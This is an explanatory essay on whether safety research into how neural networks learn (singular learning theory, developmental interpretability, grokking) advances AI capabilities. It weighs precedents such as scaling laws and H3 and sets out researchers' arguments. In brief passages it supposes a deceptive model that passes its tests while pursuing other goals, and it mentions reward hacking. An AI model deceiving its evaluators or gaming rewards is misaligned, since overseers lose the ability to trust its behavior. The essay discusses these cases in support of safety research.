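# Does safety research on how neural networks learn speed up AI capabilities? Singular learning theory, developmental interpretability and grokking

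## What this research studies and how it could help build stronger models

The science of deep learning studies how neural networks learn, what they learn and how they generalize, meaning how they behave on inputs that were not in their training data. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Engineers can specify each of these steps exactly, but they cannot predict what a large model will have learned by the end.

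Some AI safety researchers study this gap because they think alignment depends on closing it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, while capabilities are what the system can do. Understanding training better can also help developers train stronger models, and safety researchers call this unintended help a capabilities externality. Researchers on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the field debates in public, disagree about whether safety-motivated work on learning and generalization advances capabilities more than it advances alignment.

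### Hobbhahn's case for a science of deep learning

In autumn 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposed a research agenda called the science of deep learning. *Science of Deep Learning* (2022) defines the term roughly as "understanding DL systems and how they learn concepts". A project starts from an odd phenomenon in trained networks. Researchers find out when it appears, look inside the network for the mechanism, and state a hypothesis precise enough that two people could agree on an experiment to test it. Success means understanding networks well enough to predict whether one will acquire a given property from its size, data, compute and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the developer fixes before training).

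Hobbhahn thinks this matters to alignment mainly because testing has limits. Suppose developers have good grounds to believe that a model of a certain size is honest but that one a hundred times larger would be deceptive, behaving well while pursuing other goals whenever it gets the chance. Testing the larger model's answers would reveal little, because a deceptive model would pass the tests. A theory that predicted deception from the training setup would avoid this problem, much as a nuclear physicist can calculate a bomb's yield without exploding it. Hobbhahn adds that the field rewards better benchmark scores over explanations, so the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them keeps growing.

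The agenda is also a bet that the dangerous systems will be neural networks trained with SGD or something close to it. Hobbhahn excludes some questions, such as how SGD differs from Adam, a popular alternative, because he considers that one only vaguely relevant to alignment and thinks enough people already work on it. That question is about as close to pure capabilities research as the subject gets, so the choice of questions already partly limits the externality.

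### Grokking and the free energy of a solution

Grokking is one phenomenon on Hobbhahn's list. A small network learning modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) fits its training examples early but keeps failing on unseen ones until, after much more training, it abruptly starts getting them right. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that at least two solutions fit the same training data, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The two solutions have nearly the same training loss.

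The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT), which offers a way to compare such solutions. SLT concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. A model is "singular" when many settings of the weights give the same behavior. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a dead neuron, which outputs zero on every input. The weights that carry its output onward can take any value without changing the model's behavior.

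The theory measures this slack with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. The volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like ε raised to the power λ as ε shrinks. If the data determine all d parameters, λ equals d/2, and every direction that the data leave free lowers it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a loss of (u + v)². Only the sum of the two parameters matters, so the good settings form a strip instead of a spot, and λ is ½ instead of the 1 it would be if the data determined both parameters. A solution with a low λ is simple in this sense.

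Fit and simplicity come together in the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the weight that Bayesian learning gives to a region of parameter settings. For n training examples it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region. The first term grows with every example the solution predicts badly. The second comes from volume: n examples can tell apart losses that differ by about 1/n, so the settings that still look as good as the best one fill a volume of about n to the power −λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. Learning favors the solution with the lower F.

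Suppose solution A has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, and solution B has loss 0.09 and λ = 50. B predicts better and is far more complex. With natural logarithms:

| Training examples (n) | F of A | F of B | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 | A |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 | neither |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 | B |

The complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of n, while the advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, so B must eventually become more probable than A. The switch is abrupt because probability is proportional to e to the power −F. Near the crossing point, about a thousand extra examples move the odds from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B. In SLT, this is a phase transition, meaning a change in which kind of solution learning favors. Someone watching only the model's behavior would see little change for 48,000 examples and then a jump.

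*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) treats such a competition as an alignment problem. A might be a simple solution with the wrong goals, and B the complicated one the developers wanted. Even if the training data are flawless, in that B fits them best, learning may still settle on A because there are too few examples for B's better fit to outweigh its complexity. A capabilities researcher looking at the same table would see a model stuck at a loss of 0.10 when 0.09 was available, and would want to know how to make it switch to B sooner. The disagreement over SLT starts from these two readings.

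The n in the formula counts examples, not training steps, and the formula describes Bayesian learning, while real developers use SGD. Grokking shows the difference because the dataset stays fixed while the network moves from one solution to another. The two solutions have nearly equal loss, and the formula favors the one that generalizes because it has the lower λ. But as Cullen and colleagues stress, the formula does not determine when SGD will reach that solution. The network also moves from a complex solution to a simpler one, the reverse of the example above.

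### Developmental interpretability

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen during training are nonetheless phase transitions of this kind, because the shape of the loss around each solution governs both SGD and Bayesian learning. They built a research program on this conjecture, proposing to understand a network by following how its internal structure forms, one transition at a time. Most interpretability work takes a finished model apart. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares that work to anatomy and the developmental approach to embryology.

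A common example is the induction head, a small circuit that finds the previous occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. In a 2022 study of 34 language models, described by Kendiukhov, every model with more than one layer formed these circuits abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, and became much better at using its context at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues want to detect changes like this, trace them to particular weights, and tell evaluators when and where to look. At best, developers could then stop or steer a training run before the model develops deceptive tendencies.

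The measurement methods are still rough. Ji and colleagues examined all 144 components of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, at 154 points in its training. They compared a curvature measure used in estimating λ with how much each component mattered to a bracket-matching task. Changes in the two had a median correlation of 0.51, but largely because of a trend shared across the whole model, so this measure shows more clearly that a model is changing than where. They also found that the standard way of estimating λ at this scale moves each weight by several times its own size, which is enough to alter the model's predictions.

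### Five routes to stronger models

In a comment on the 2023 proposal, Mikhail Samin asked whether the researchers expected to spot the conditions for a phase transition before it happened and, if so, whether that would help advance capabilities. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, answered the technical question. Answering the question about capabilities requires some explanation of how spotting those conditions could help build stronger models.

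This research could help build stronger models by improving the optimizer, the rule that converts the slope of the loss into a change of weights. A better rule reaches the same loss with less computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review by fourteen researchers, lists theoretically motivated optimizers among the practical results that theory has already produced. If safety-motivated work were contributing here, the designers of a new optimizer would credit it, the optimizer would beat a well-tuned rival at equal compute, and developers would adopt it for large runs. A paper that only explains why an existing optimizer works would not count. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a response to the review from someone who works in the area, reports a good understanding of what SGD and Adam do during training, but not of why some optimizers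 lead to better generalization than others.

Choosing training data looks like the more direct way for SLT to help build stronger models. Hoogland points out that alignment techniques are ordinary training techniques with different data. Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker of math answers produces reasoning models, and reinforcement learning against human preferences produces polite ones. *Patterning* (2026) aims to choose data so that a model acquires a particular internal structure, and anyone who learns to do this can aim for honesty or for skill at mathematics. A capabilities gain would show up as higher scores than developers' existing data filters achieve with the same number of training tokens. If two models reached the same loss and the same scores, but one behaved better in situations the training data did not cover, that would be an alignment gain.

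Research on training dynamics could also lead to better architectures, or arrangements of a network's parts. In a comment under *Science of Deep Learning*, interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy imagined someone discovering that only certain parts of a component matter for performance. A developer then removes the rest, scales up what remains, and gets a better model. Evidence that this had happened would include a new design that follows from a published finding and a comparison, at matched compute, with a model that keeps the original component. The gains may be modest, since Simon and colleagues cite computer vision work in which two quite different architectures performed about equally well once researchers matched compute, data and training recipe.

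Predictable scaling has the clearest record so far. Large training runs are expensive, and developers waste fewer of them when they can forecast the results from small ones. The best learning rate normally shifts as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how the learning rate and initial weights must change with width for a network to keep learning new features however wide it becomes, and under that rule the best setting stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and carry the setting over to a large one. Evidence that the research helps here would be fewer full-size trial runs and accurate forecasts of a large model's loss or particular abilities. Hobbhahn wants forecasts of abilities in order to know about dangerous ones before training creates them, so success here would help both safety and capabilities.

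The last way this research could help build stronger models is by attracting people who go on to build them. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a directory of safety agendas, estimates that the field has 10 to 50 full-time researchers, few enough that a handful of arrivals or departures would matter. Interesting mathematics attracts mathematicians and physicists, and some of them may end up building models. Hobbhahn presents the same attraction as a benefit, since academics who have no patience for abstract arguments about AI risk may join because of the technical questions and then stay to work on safety. To decide between these possibilities, it would help to know from career records where people who entered through safety-funded programs work five years later, and what they would probably have done otherwise.

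### Three questions that the debate runs together

Whether such research helps capabilities at all is the easiest question to settle, because a single method adopted to build stronger models would show that it does. Hardly anyone disputes that it could. *Science of Deep Learning* concedes that understanding any part of the training process can add to dangerous capabilities, and recommends sharing some results only with trusted colleagues.

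Researchers disagree about whether this work helps capabilities more than alignment. Hobbhahn thinks most projects have a "defender's advantage". *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* makes the same claim for interpretability tools, on the grounds that alignment needs understanding more than capabilities do. Current practice lends this some support, since according to Simon and colleagues, developers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work. Conmy doubted that any insight into why SGD works could avoid contributing to capabilities, and asked for a positive case that alignment gains more. Hobbhahn granted that some of the work could be capabilities research and called for caution. Neither had a way to measure the two effects on the same scale, and listing useful applications on one side cannot show which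 effect is larger.

The counterfactual effect of this research depends on how soon others would have found the same results without it. Conmy argued that the field is not neglected, since everyone who builds models would like to know why they work. He meant this as a reason for safety researchers to work on something else, but it also weakens the worry about capabilities, because publishing a result a little earlier speeds up very little if many others are close to it. Another commenter replied that SGD works so well that few people bother to understand the models it produces. *Quick Paper Review*, an Alignment Forum post about the 2026 review, likewise describes pessimism about deep learning theory among AI developers, academics and all but three or four independent safety groups. If that is right, a working theory might reach developers years before they would have found it themselves,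 which would increase both the gain to alignment and the help to capabilities.

The same comparison applies to deciding whether to withhold a result. If three other groups are about to publish it, withholding it delays nobody and keeps it from other safety researchers in the meantime.

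## Grokking studies and the record of earlier training science

Researchers at OpenAI and Google described grokking in January 2022. A safety-motivated team explained one case in detail a year later, and many groups have since tried to make grokking happen sooner. If work on training dynamics easily leads to stronger models, some sign of that should have appeared by now.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

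Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of a table for division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to do equally well there.

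The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, with 25 to 30 percent of the table available for training, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other adjustments. Power and colleagues concluded that long training might make up for scarce data with more computation. This idea, the one with the most obvious commercial use, was published a year before the safety-motivated analysis.

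Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to understand why models suddenly acquire new behaviors, including harmful ones such as reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out what the trained network was computing.

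It was adding by rotation. The network turns each number a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, which places a on a circle. It combines the values for a and b with the usual trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine for a + b. Each candidate answer c then receives a score close to

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the chosen values of k,

which is highest when c is the correct answer. One value of k would not be enough. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the wrong one about 1.4. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. Deleting all the others improved it slightly.

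Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two progress measures. The restricted loss measures the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept. The excluded loss measures its error on the training examples when those five are removed, so it stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as it comes to rely on rotation. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized. Between then and pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers, so the rotation circuit had formed well before the test scores improved.

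The researchers had to know the five frequencies before they could compute either of these measures, and they learned them from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability published in November 2026, reports that researchers still typically derive a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier saved copies. This makes it equally hard for developers to use such a measure to speed up a run in progress and for safety teams to use one as an early warning.

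### What Hobbhahn and Nanda expected

Hobbhahn used the grokking analysis as a test case in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*. He saw some chance that it would improve capabilities in the long run but still thought publishing it was right. In the comments, Nanda asked what the specific concern was and argued that this kind of interpretability work was the least likely to cause trouble, because it dealt with toy models and puzzles far from the frontier. Nanda thought any help to capabilities would probably be indirect. The work might contribute to a broader science of deep learning that later produced better models, or it might get more people excited about interpretability, some of whose work would then help capabilities. Nanda rated the alignment benefit as only minor to moderate but still expected it to outweigh these diffuse effects.

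Hobbhahn agreed about the balance but described how the harm could happen. The analysis would help people understand fast generalization, and others would use that understanding to modify training so that models learn faster. This account is specific enough to compare with what people did next.

### Attempts to speed up grokking

*Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024), from Seoul National University, reported the largest early speed-up. The researchers treated the sequence of gradients for each weight as a signal, like a sound recording. They guessed that the fast-changing part of the signal leads to memorization and the slow-changing part to generalization, so they added an average of past gradients to each new one. On multiplication modulo 97, an ordinary run took 39,890 steps to reach 95 percent accuracy, while their method took 2,940. With well-chosen weight decay, it needed about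 50 times fewer steps than the ordinary run, but each step took longer, so training was about 20 times faster in actual time. On a handwritten-digit task, the delay before generalization shrank by a factor of 22.

The researchers had set up these tasks so that grokking would occur, and the text task used a small network that classified film reviews, not a large language model. Lee and colleagues also drew only slightly on safety work. They cite the 2023 analysis among many other papers and credit it with showing that the network learns slow, generalizing patterns, but they present signal processing as their starting point.

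A similar idea did work on larger language models. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier, 2024) modifies AdamW, the standard optimizer, to keep one average of recent gradients and another reaching back thousands of steps. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. This would be a substantial capabilities gain if it held at larger sizes. But Pagliardini and colleagues discuss Grokfast only to explain that its design did not suit them because averaging an already averaged gradient weakens the influence of recent gradients. They identify a 2019 optimizer with several averages as the closest earlier work. The resemblance to Grokfast isn't evidence that grokking research led to the new optimizer.

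Muon is the optimizer in this literature that has clearly reached large models, but grokking research took it from capabilities work. Muon uses a step called orthogonalization to keep a few directions from dominating each update to a weight matrix. According to the blogger varunneal, it came out of a contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), at Microsoft, later tested it on small arithmetic tasks in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, where it cut the average time to grok from 153 passes through the data to 103. They cite Nanda and colleagues' paper only to justify their choice of tasks.

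Even that speed-up depends on how one measures it. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, traced it to orthogonalization and found that Muon was slower than AdamW on modular subtraction. On addition, a stripped-down version of Muon reached 95 percent accuracy in 1,395 steps, against 1,750 for ordinary Muon. But its accuracy then collapsed in six of eight runs, and it took 3,800 steps on average to reach 95 percent and stay there. Using the rotation circuit as a reference, Wang also found that networks trained with Muon spread their number representations over many frequencies instead of a few. The safety-motivated analysis therefore helped Wang study an optimizer already in use, but did not help invent it.

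Separate evidence supports Muon's value for large models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, with the biggest gains in coding and commonsense reasoning. According to the PyTorch project, which develops a widely used library for training neural networks, Chinese developers have used Muon or a variant for Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.

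More accelerators appeared in 2026. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 6 times on networks as large as 10 million parameters, and *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a median speed-up of 8.6 times. Both methods keep a norm, a measure of overall magnitude inside the network, from growing. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes a third method, GrokAlign, which beat Grokfast on four small tasks. *Radial Suppression* gives as background the three stages that Nanda and colleagues found, but derives its penalty from its own geometric analysis.

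It is unclear whether any of these would help a large model. They shorten the delay that occurs when a network goes over the same small dataset thousands of times, whereas developers typically show a language model most of its training text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such delays in ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They found no single jump. The model memorized different groups of text at different times, and its scores on related benchmark questions rose later, with longer delays for harder material. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found comparable delays for five grammatical phenomena.

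The work by Li's team comes closest to the path that Hobbhahn described. They studied OLMoE, a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks. They suspected that these routes would become more alike across examples as the model began to generalize, and they cite the 2023 analysis as one of three findings that suggested this. The routes did converge, even after the training loss had flattened. Measuring the convergence takes almost no compute, and the measure tracks benchmark scores. Developers otherwise get those scores by fine-tuning and testing each saved copy of the model, so the measure could save them some evaluation effort. But Li's team did not train a better model, and safety evaluators could also use the measure to see when a model has begun to generalize and decide when to test it.

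*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, returns to the older hope of making up for scarce data. It suggests that much longer training might help once developers run out of good human text, but it presents no experiment showing that this works for a large model.

Nanda's forecast has held up reasonably well. Almost four years of follow-ups include no stronger model that can be traced to the 2023 analysis. But Nanda expected any effect to be diffuse, and citations are a poor way to detect that. An engineer who read the paper and later had a better idea about regularization might never mention it.

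### Training science that did reach large models

Other work on how networks train has had effects that are much easier to trace. In 2018, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, working with OpenAI, published a way to estimate how many examples a developer should process in each step. Their gradient noise scale is approximately

B = tr(Σ) / |G|²,

where G is the average gradient over all the data and tr(Σ) measures how much the gradients of single examples vary around it. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B, so at this size the noise is about as strong as the signal. Smaller batches need many more steps, and much larger ones use up examples for little benefit. In their model, a run at exactly this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3 states that the team measured the noise scale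 during training to guide its choice of batch size, which is about as direct a link as one could ask for.

Scaling laws had a larger effect. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computation. With enough data, loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 percent. The improvement was small but predictable, which gave developers a reason to pay for much larger models. The GPT-3 team cited this analysis when it chose to train a very large model on fewer tokens than usual. DeepMind researchers corrected the recommended balance of parameters and data in 2022. A Baidu team had reported similar curves in 2017, so without OpenAI's work someone else would probably have developed the idea further, perhaps a few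 years later.

Whether this counts as a capabilities externality depends on the researchers' motives. Amodei had co-written a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety problems, and all three people who wrote the 2018 work later helped found Anthropic. But the purpose of both papers was to offer ways to train larger models efficiently. A LessWrong commenter who had done early work on learning from human feedback argued that safety-minded people had sped up capabilities almost entirely through deliberate attempts at a large advance, such as GPT-3. On that view, scaling laws show how powerful training science can be, but they don't show that safety research unintentionally advances capabilities.

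The method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones was not developed for safety reasons. In 2022 its developers, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning cost 7 percent as much as the full training run. The method is the relevant precedent for SLT because it shows that an abstract theory of learning can save developers money.

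H3, a neural network layer, is the best candidate for a real case of safety research speeding up capabilities. In 2022, Anthropic researchers doing safety-motivated work on how language models work internally described induction heads, which look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Later that year Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, mainly at Stanford, were trying to improve state space models, which carry a running summary of a text instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. They turned the induction head's lookup into a test. Existing state space models did badly on it, so the team designed H3, which could do the task. A 125-million-parameter model that combined H3 with two ordinary attention layers predicted text better than a comparable transformer.

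Mamba, which Dao and Albert Gu published in 2023, simplified the H3 block, and the 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* combines Mamba layers with attention. This connects an interpretability finding to a large model, but it is harder to say how much the finding contributed. The H3 team also used a second test, associative recall, which is older than the work on induction heads and requires much the same skill. They might well have built the same layer with that test alone.

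### The one-example challenge

In one LessWrong thread, a commenter argued that good interpretability tools are debugging tools of a type "known to be very useful for capability progress". Another asked for an example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and estimated that such research had "pretty much zero" capabilities externalities. A respondent offered Hyena, a successor to H3 that cites the induction-head work, but said the example depended on whether Hyena delivered the results promised in its paper.

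None of the cases here clearly meets the challenge. Scaling laws decisively influenced a major advance, but they treat the network as a black box and predict its loss from its size. The noise scale and the transfer of settings describe how training behaves, not what a particular network has learned. H3 did use a finding about the insides of models, but an older test was available, so "decisively" is too strong. No advance followed from the grokking analysis. A different skeptic on LessWrong argued that useful capabilities insights usually come from a coarser level of description than individual circuits, which would lead us to expect this pattern. The skeptic's examples were the 2022 correction to the scaling laws, decades-old ideas from classical optimization, and the transformer, which came from arranging computation to suit parallel hardware.

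The challenge is also narrower than the question about the science of deep learning, because it concerns only transparency. The precedents that clearly helped developers were about training. Safety research on optimization or scaling is much closer to those precedents than Nanda's work was, so interpretability's clean record is less reassuring about such research.

### An estimate of under one percent

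The commenter who had worked on human feedback also estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. The commenter reasoned that adding 10 percent more people to capabilities work might speed it up by only 3 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and computing power matters so much. The total then stays below 1 percent as long as safety researchers are less than a third as useful to capabilities as those extra people would be. If progress instead grew in proportion to the number of researchers, safety researchers would have to be less than a tenth as useful as people working directly on capabilities to keep the total below 1 percent (0.10 × 0.10).

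A 1 percent speed-up would shorten a ten-year timeline by about five weeks. If that is right, avoiding every project that might advance capabilities does more harm than good, and the commenter preferred ten units of safety progress with one of capabilities to one unit of safety with none. But the inputs are guesses, and the commenter acknowledged that the argument is rough and should give way to the facts of any given case.

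An average also hides how unevenly the effect may be spread. A research program with a 2 percent chance of speeding up progress by 40 percent, and otherwise no effect, has an expected effect of 0.8 percent, so it passes the test even though the feared outcome is fifty times larger. The estimate also combines researchers whose work never involves training with those who study little else. Another participant in the thread named human feedback as a safety idea that had become important to capabilities, which would make it a single large contribution of the kind an average hides. The commenter replied that the method was an ordinary case of optimizing for what one wants, not a clever idea that only safety researchers would have had. For SLT, the spread matters more than the average because some researchers expect theory to produce results in jumps, and such a theory could show no effect on capabilities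 until shortly before it had a large one.

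## Singular learning theory: would a working theory help capabilities or alignment more?

The mathematician Daniel Murfet thinks that SLT could help developers build stronger models, but that researchers should work on it anyway. He made the case in a LessWrong comment and again in May 2024 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk.

### Murfet's argument

SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning, and Murfet acknowledges that it may never become one. If it does, it might explain why a language model's loss falls so regularly as the model grows, and how in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) emerges with scale. Developers could then try to improve the scaling exponent or produce the same abilities in smaller models. Some experiments already suggest that certain kinds of training data lead to in-context learning.

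A larger scaling exponent would greatly reduce the number of parameters needed to lower a model's loss. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters at the exponent OpenAI measured in 2020, 0.076, but would take about 1,000 times as many at 0.1. Other theorists are trying to improve scaling without SLT. *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a talk hosted by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, proposes using statistical mechanics to select training data so that error falls faster than the usual curve.

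On alignment, Murfet starts from the premise that people can hardly align what they don't understand. The relevant features of intelligence may arise for fundamental reasons in any sufficiently capable system. If so, researchers could study them in today's models and expect the findings to hold in later ones. Otherwise, he thinks, developers have to get lucky and stay lucky as systems grow.

Murfet was more specific in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Developers align models largely by changing what they train on, for instance by adding human feedback. But some patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, explain so much that a model may learn them in a form that survives a large change of circumstances. The behavior that developers add through feedback may be less robust and break first, leaving a model that is still capable but no longer aligned. Murfet credits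 this worry to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. He hopes researchers will one day use SLT to measure which learned structures are robust, though he called that a motivating story without much support so far.

Murfet sees capabilities as a different kind of problem. He thinks deep learning worked because it was, in some sense, easy. In his view, large learning machines do well if people make fairly sensible choices, and little of the progress needed theory as deep as that in mathematics or physics. He concludes in his comment that "we seem to know enough to get to AGI" (AI with general human-level abilities) but not enough to align it, so "we have to take some risks." He told Filan that it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years.

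He compares SLT to thermodynamics, which engineers didn't need to build steam engines but which helped them go further once the machines had become too big and complex for tinkering. Murfet adds that people could build trains without thermodynamics but probably not rockets. Hoogland uses the same history to argue for safety research, since engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. The comparison makes it plausible that one theory would help both capabilities and safety, but we can't tell from it whether AGI could be built without such a theory.

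Even if developers can reach AGI without theory, theory could get them there sooner. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an idea that cut the computation needed for a given model tenfold would have the same effect as about 17 months of growth. Murfet regards the added harm as unimportant if capabilities are going to arrive anyway, but 17 months could matter a lot to people trying to solve alignment first.

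He acknowledged that he was uncertain. He said experiments tend to yield insight in proportion to the effort, but solving one theoretical problem can suddenly make many other things clear, so his answer could look "extremely foolish" within six months. He and his colleagues favor research directions that seem to help alignment enough to justify the risk, but they have no systematic way to judge this.

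### When each side needs the theory

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for developmental interpretability, got Murfet interested in alignment. Murfet said in the interview that they differ a little on the risk. To explain Gietelink Oldenziel's position, he described a world in which capabilities stall because current models can't easily represent some kinds of human reasoning. Developers might then use a theory relating data to the structures inside a model to design a better architecture. Murfet called this the main way SLT could do harm. He raised the plateau only as a possibility, so it is unclear how likely Gietelink Oldenziel thinks it is.

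Filan pointed out that it also matters whether alignment is stuck for want of theory. That gives four cases:

| | Capabilities need theory | Capabilities don't need theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs theory** | Compare how fast each would advance | Develop the theory |
| **Alignment doesn't need theory** | Avoid the theory | Compare how fast each would advance |

Murfet believes we are probably in the top right. A small calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Let a be the chance that alignment needs the theory and c the chance that capabilities need it. If B is the benefit of unblocking alignment and H the harm of unblocking capabilities, the expected value of having the theory is

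aB − cH.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose B and H both equal 1. Someone who roughly shares Murfet's view might choose a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, which gives +0.4. With those values of a and c, H would have to be more than five times B before the theory did more harm than good. Someone who expects capabilities to stall and trusts existing alignment methods might choose a = 0.2 and c = 0.4, which gives −0.2.

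When B equals H, the case in which both sides need the theory cancels out of the formula, but Filan said this was one of the cases that needed harder thought. If nobody can build AGI without the theory, publishing it starts a race between the people who use it for alignment and the people who use it for capabilities. The formula also leaves out timing and any speed-up from a theory that is useful but not necessary.

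Murfet said he would reconsider if capabilities reached a plateau and theory looked likely to be critical to getting past it. The case for stopping would be even stronger if the large developers' experimental work were also solving the core problems of alignment, because alignment would then need theory less.

### Doubts that SLT will do much for either side

All of this assumes that SLT could become a powerful theory, which some people who know it well doubt. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that it does not explain why neural networks generalize. A network can fit its training data in many ways, and training usually finds one that works well on new examples, even though most would not. The SLT explanation is that learning favors a low λ, but Skalse objects that a low λ need not mean a simple function.

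The counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that fits fourth-degree polynomials to a single point, (1, 1). The constant y = 1 and the curve y = x⁴ both pass through that point, and most people would guess the constant. The learner stores the coefficient of x⁴ as a product of five parameters, which many different settings can produce, and Skalse argues that λ therefore favors a more complicated curve. Murfet was not sure that λ does so in this example, but he agreed that someone could build a learner that favors the wrong functions. Which functions a learner favors depends on how its parameter settings map to functions, and SLT's general theorems provide little information about that mapping.

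Murfet replied that SLT comes close to explaining how very large models *can* generalize, but is far from explaining why neural networks actually do so on real data. Skalse answered that this was his criticism. Murfet also conceded that some writing about SLT had given too strong an impression. He said he saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training, and Skalse thought it might well help there.

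If Skalse is right, developers can't use SLT in its present form to predict which architecture will learn best, and safety researchers can't use it to predict whether a model will stay honest in unfamiliar situations. Skalse would rather study how a network's architecture determines which functions it tends to learn. That may be a better way to understand generalization, but it is also closer to what someone designing a stronger model would want to know.

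Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. SLT's theorems describe what happens when the number of examples grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the theorems guarantee nothing until the number of examples is exponentially large. The theorems also depend on the loss not changing at all along some directions in parameter space.

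Exactness matters because even a tiny term in the loss can change λ. For example, adding 0.000001u² to the earlier loss of (u + v)² raises λ from ½ to 1, because both parameters now affect the loss separately. With far fewer than a million examples, the learner can't detect the extra term and behaves as if λ were still ½. The simpler description therefore works over a clear range in this toy case, but Vaintrob doubts that realistic networks have such a range.

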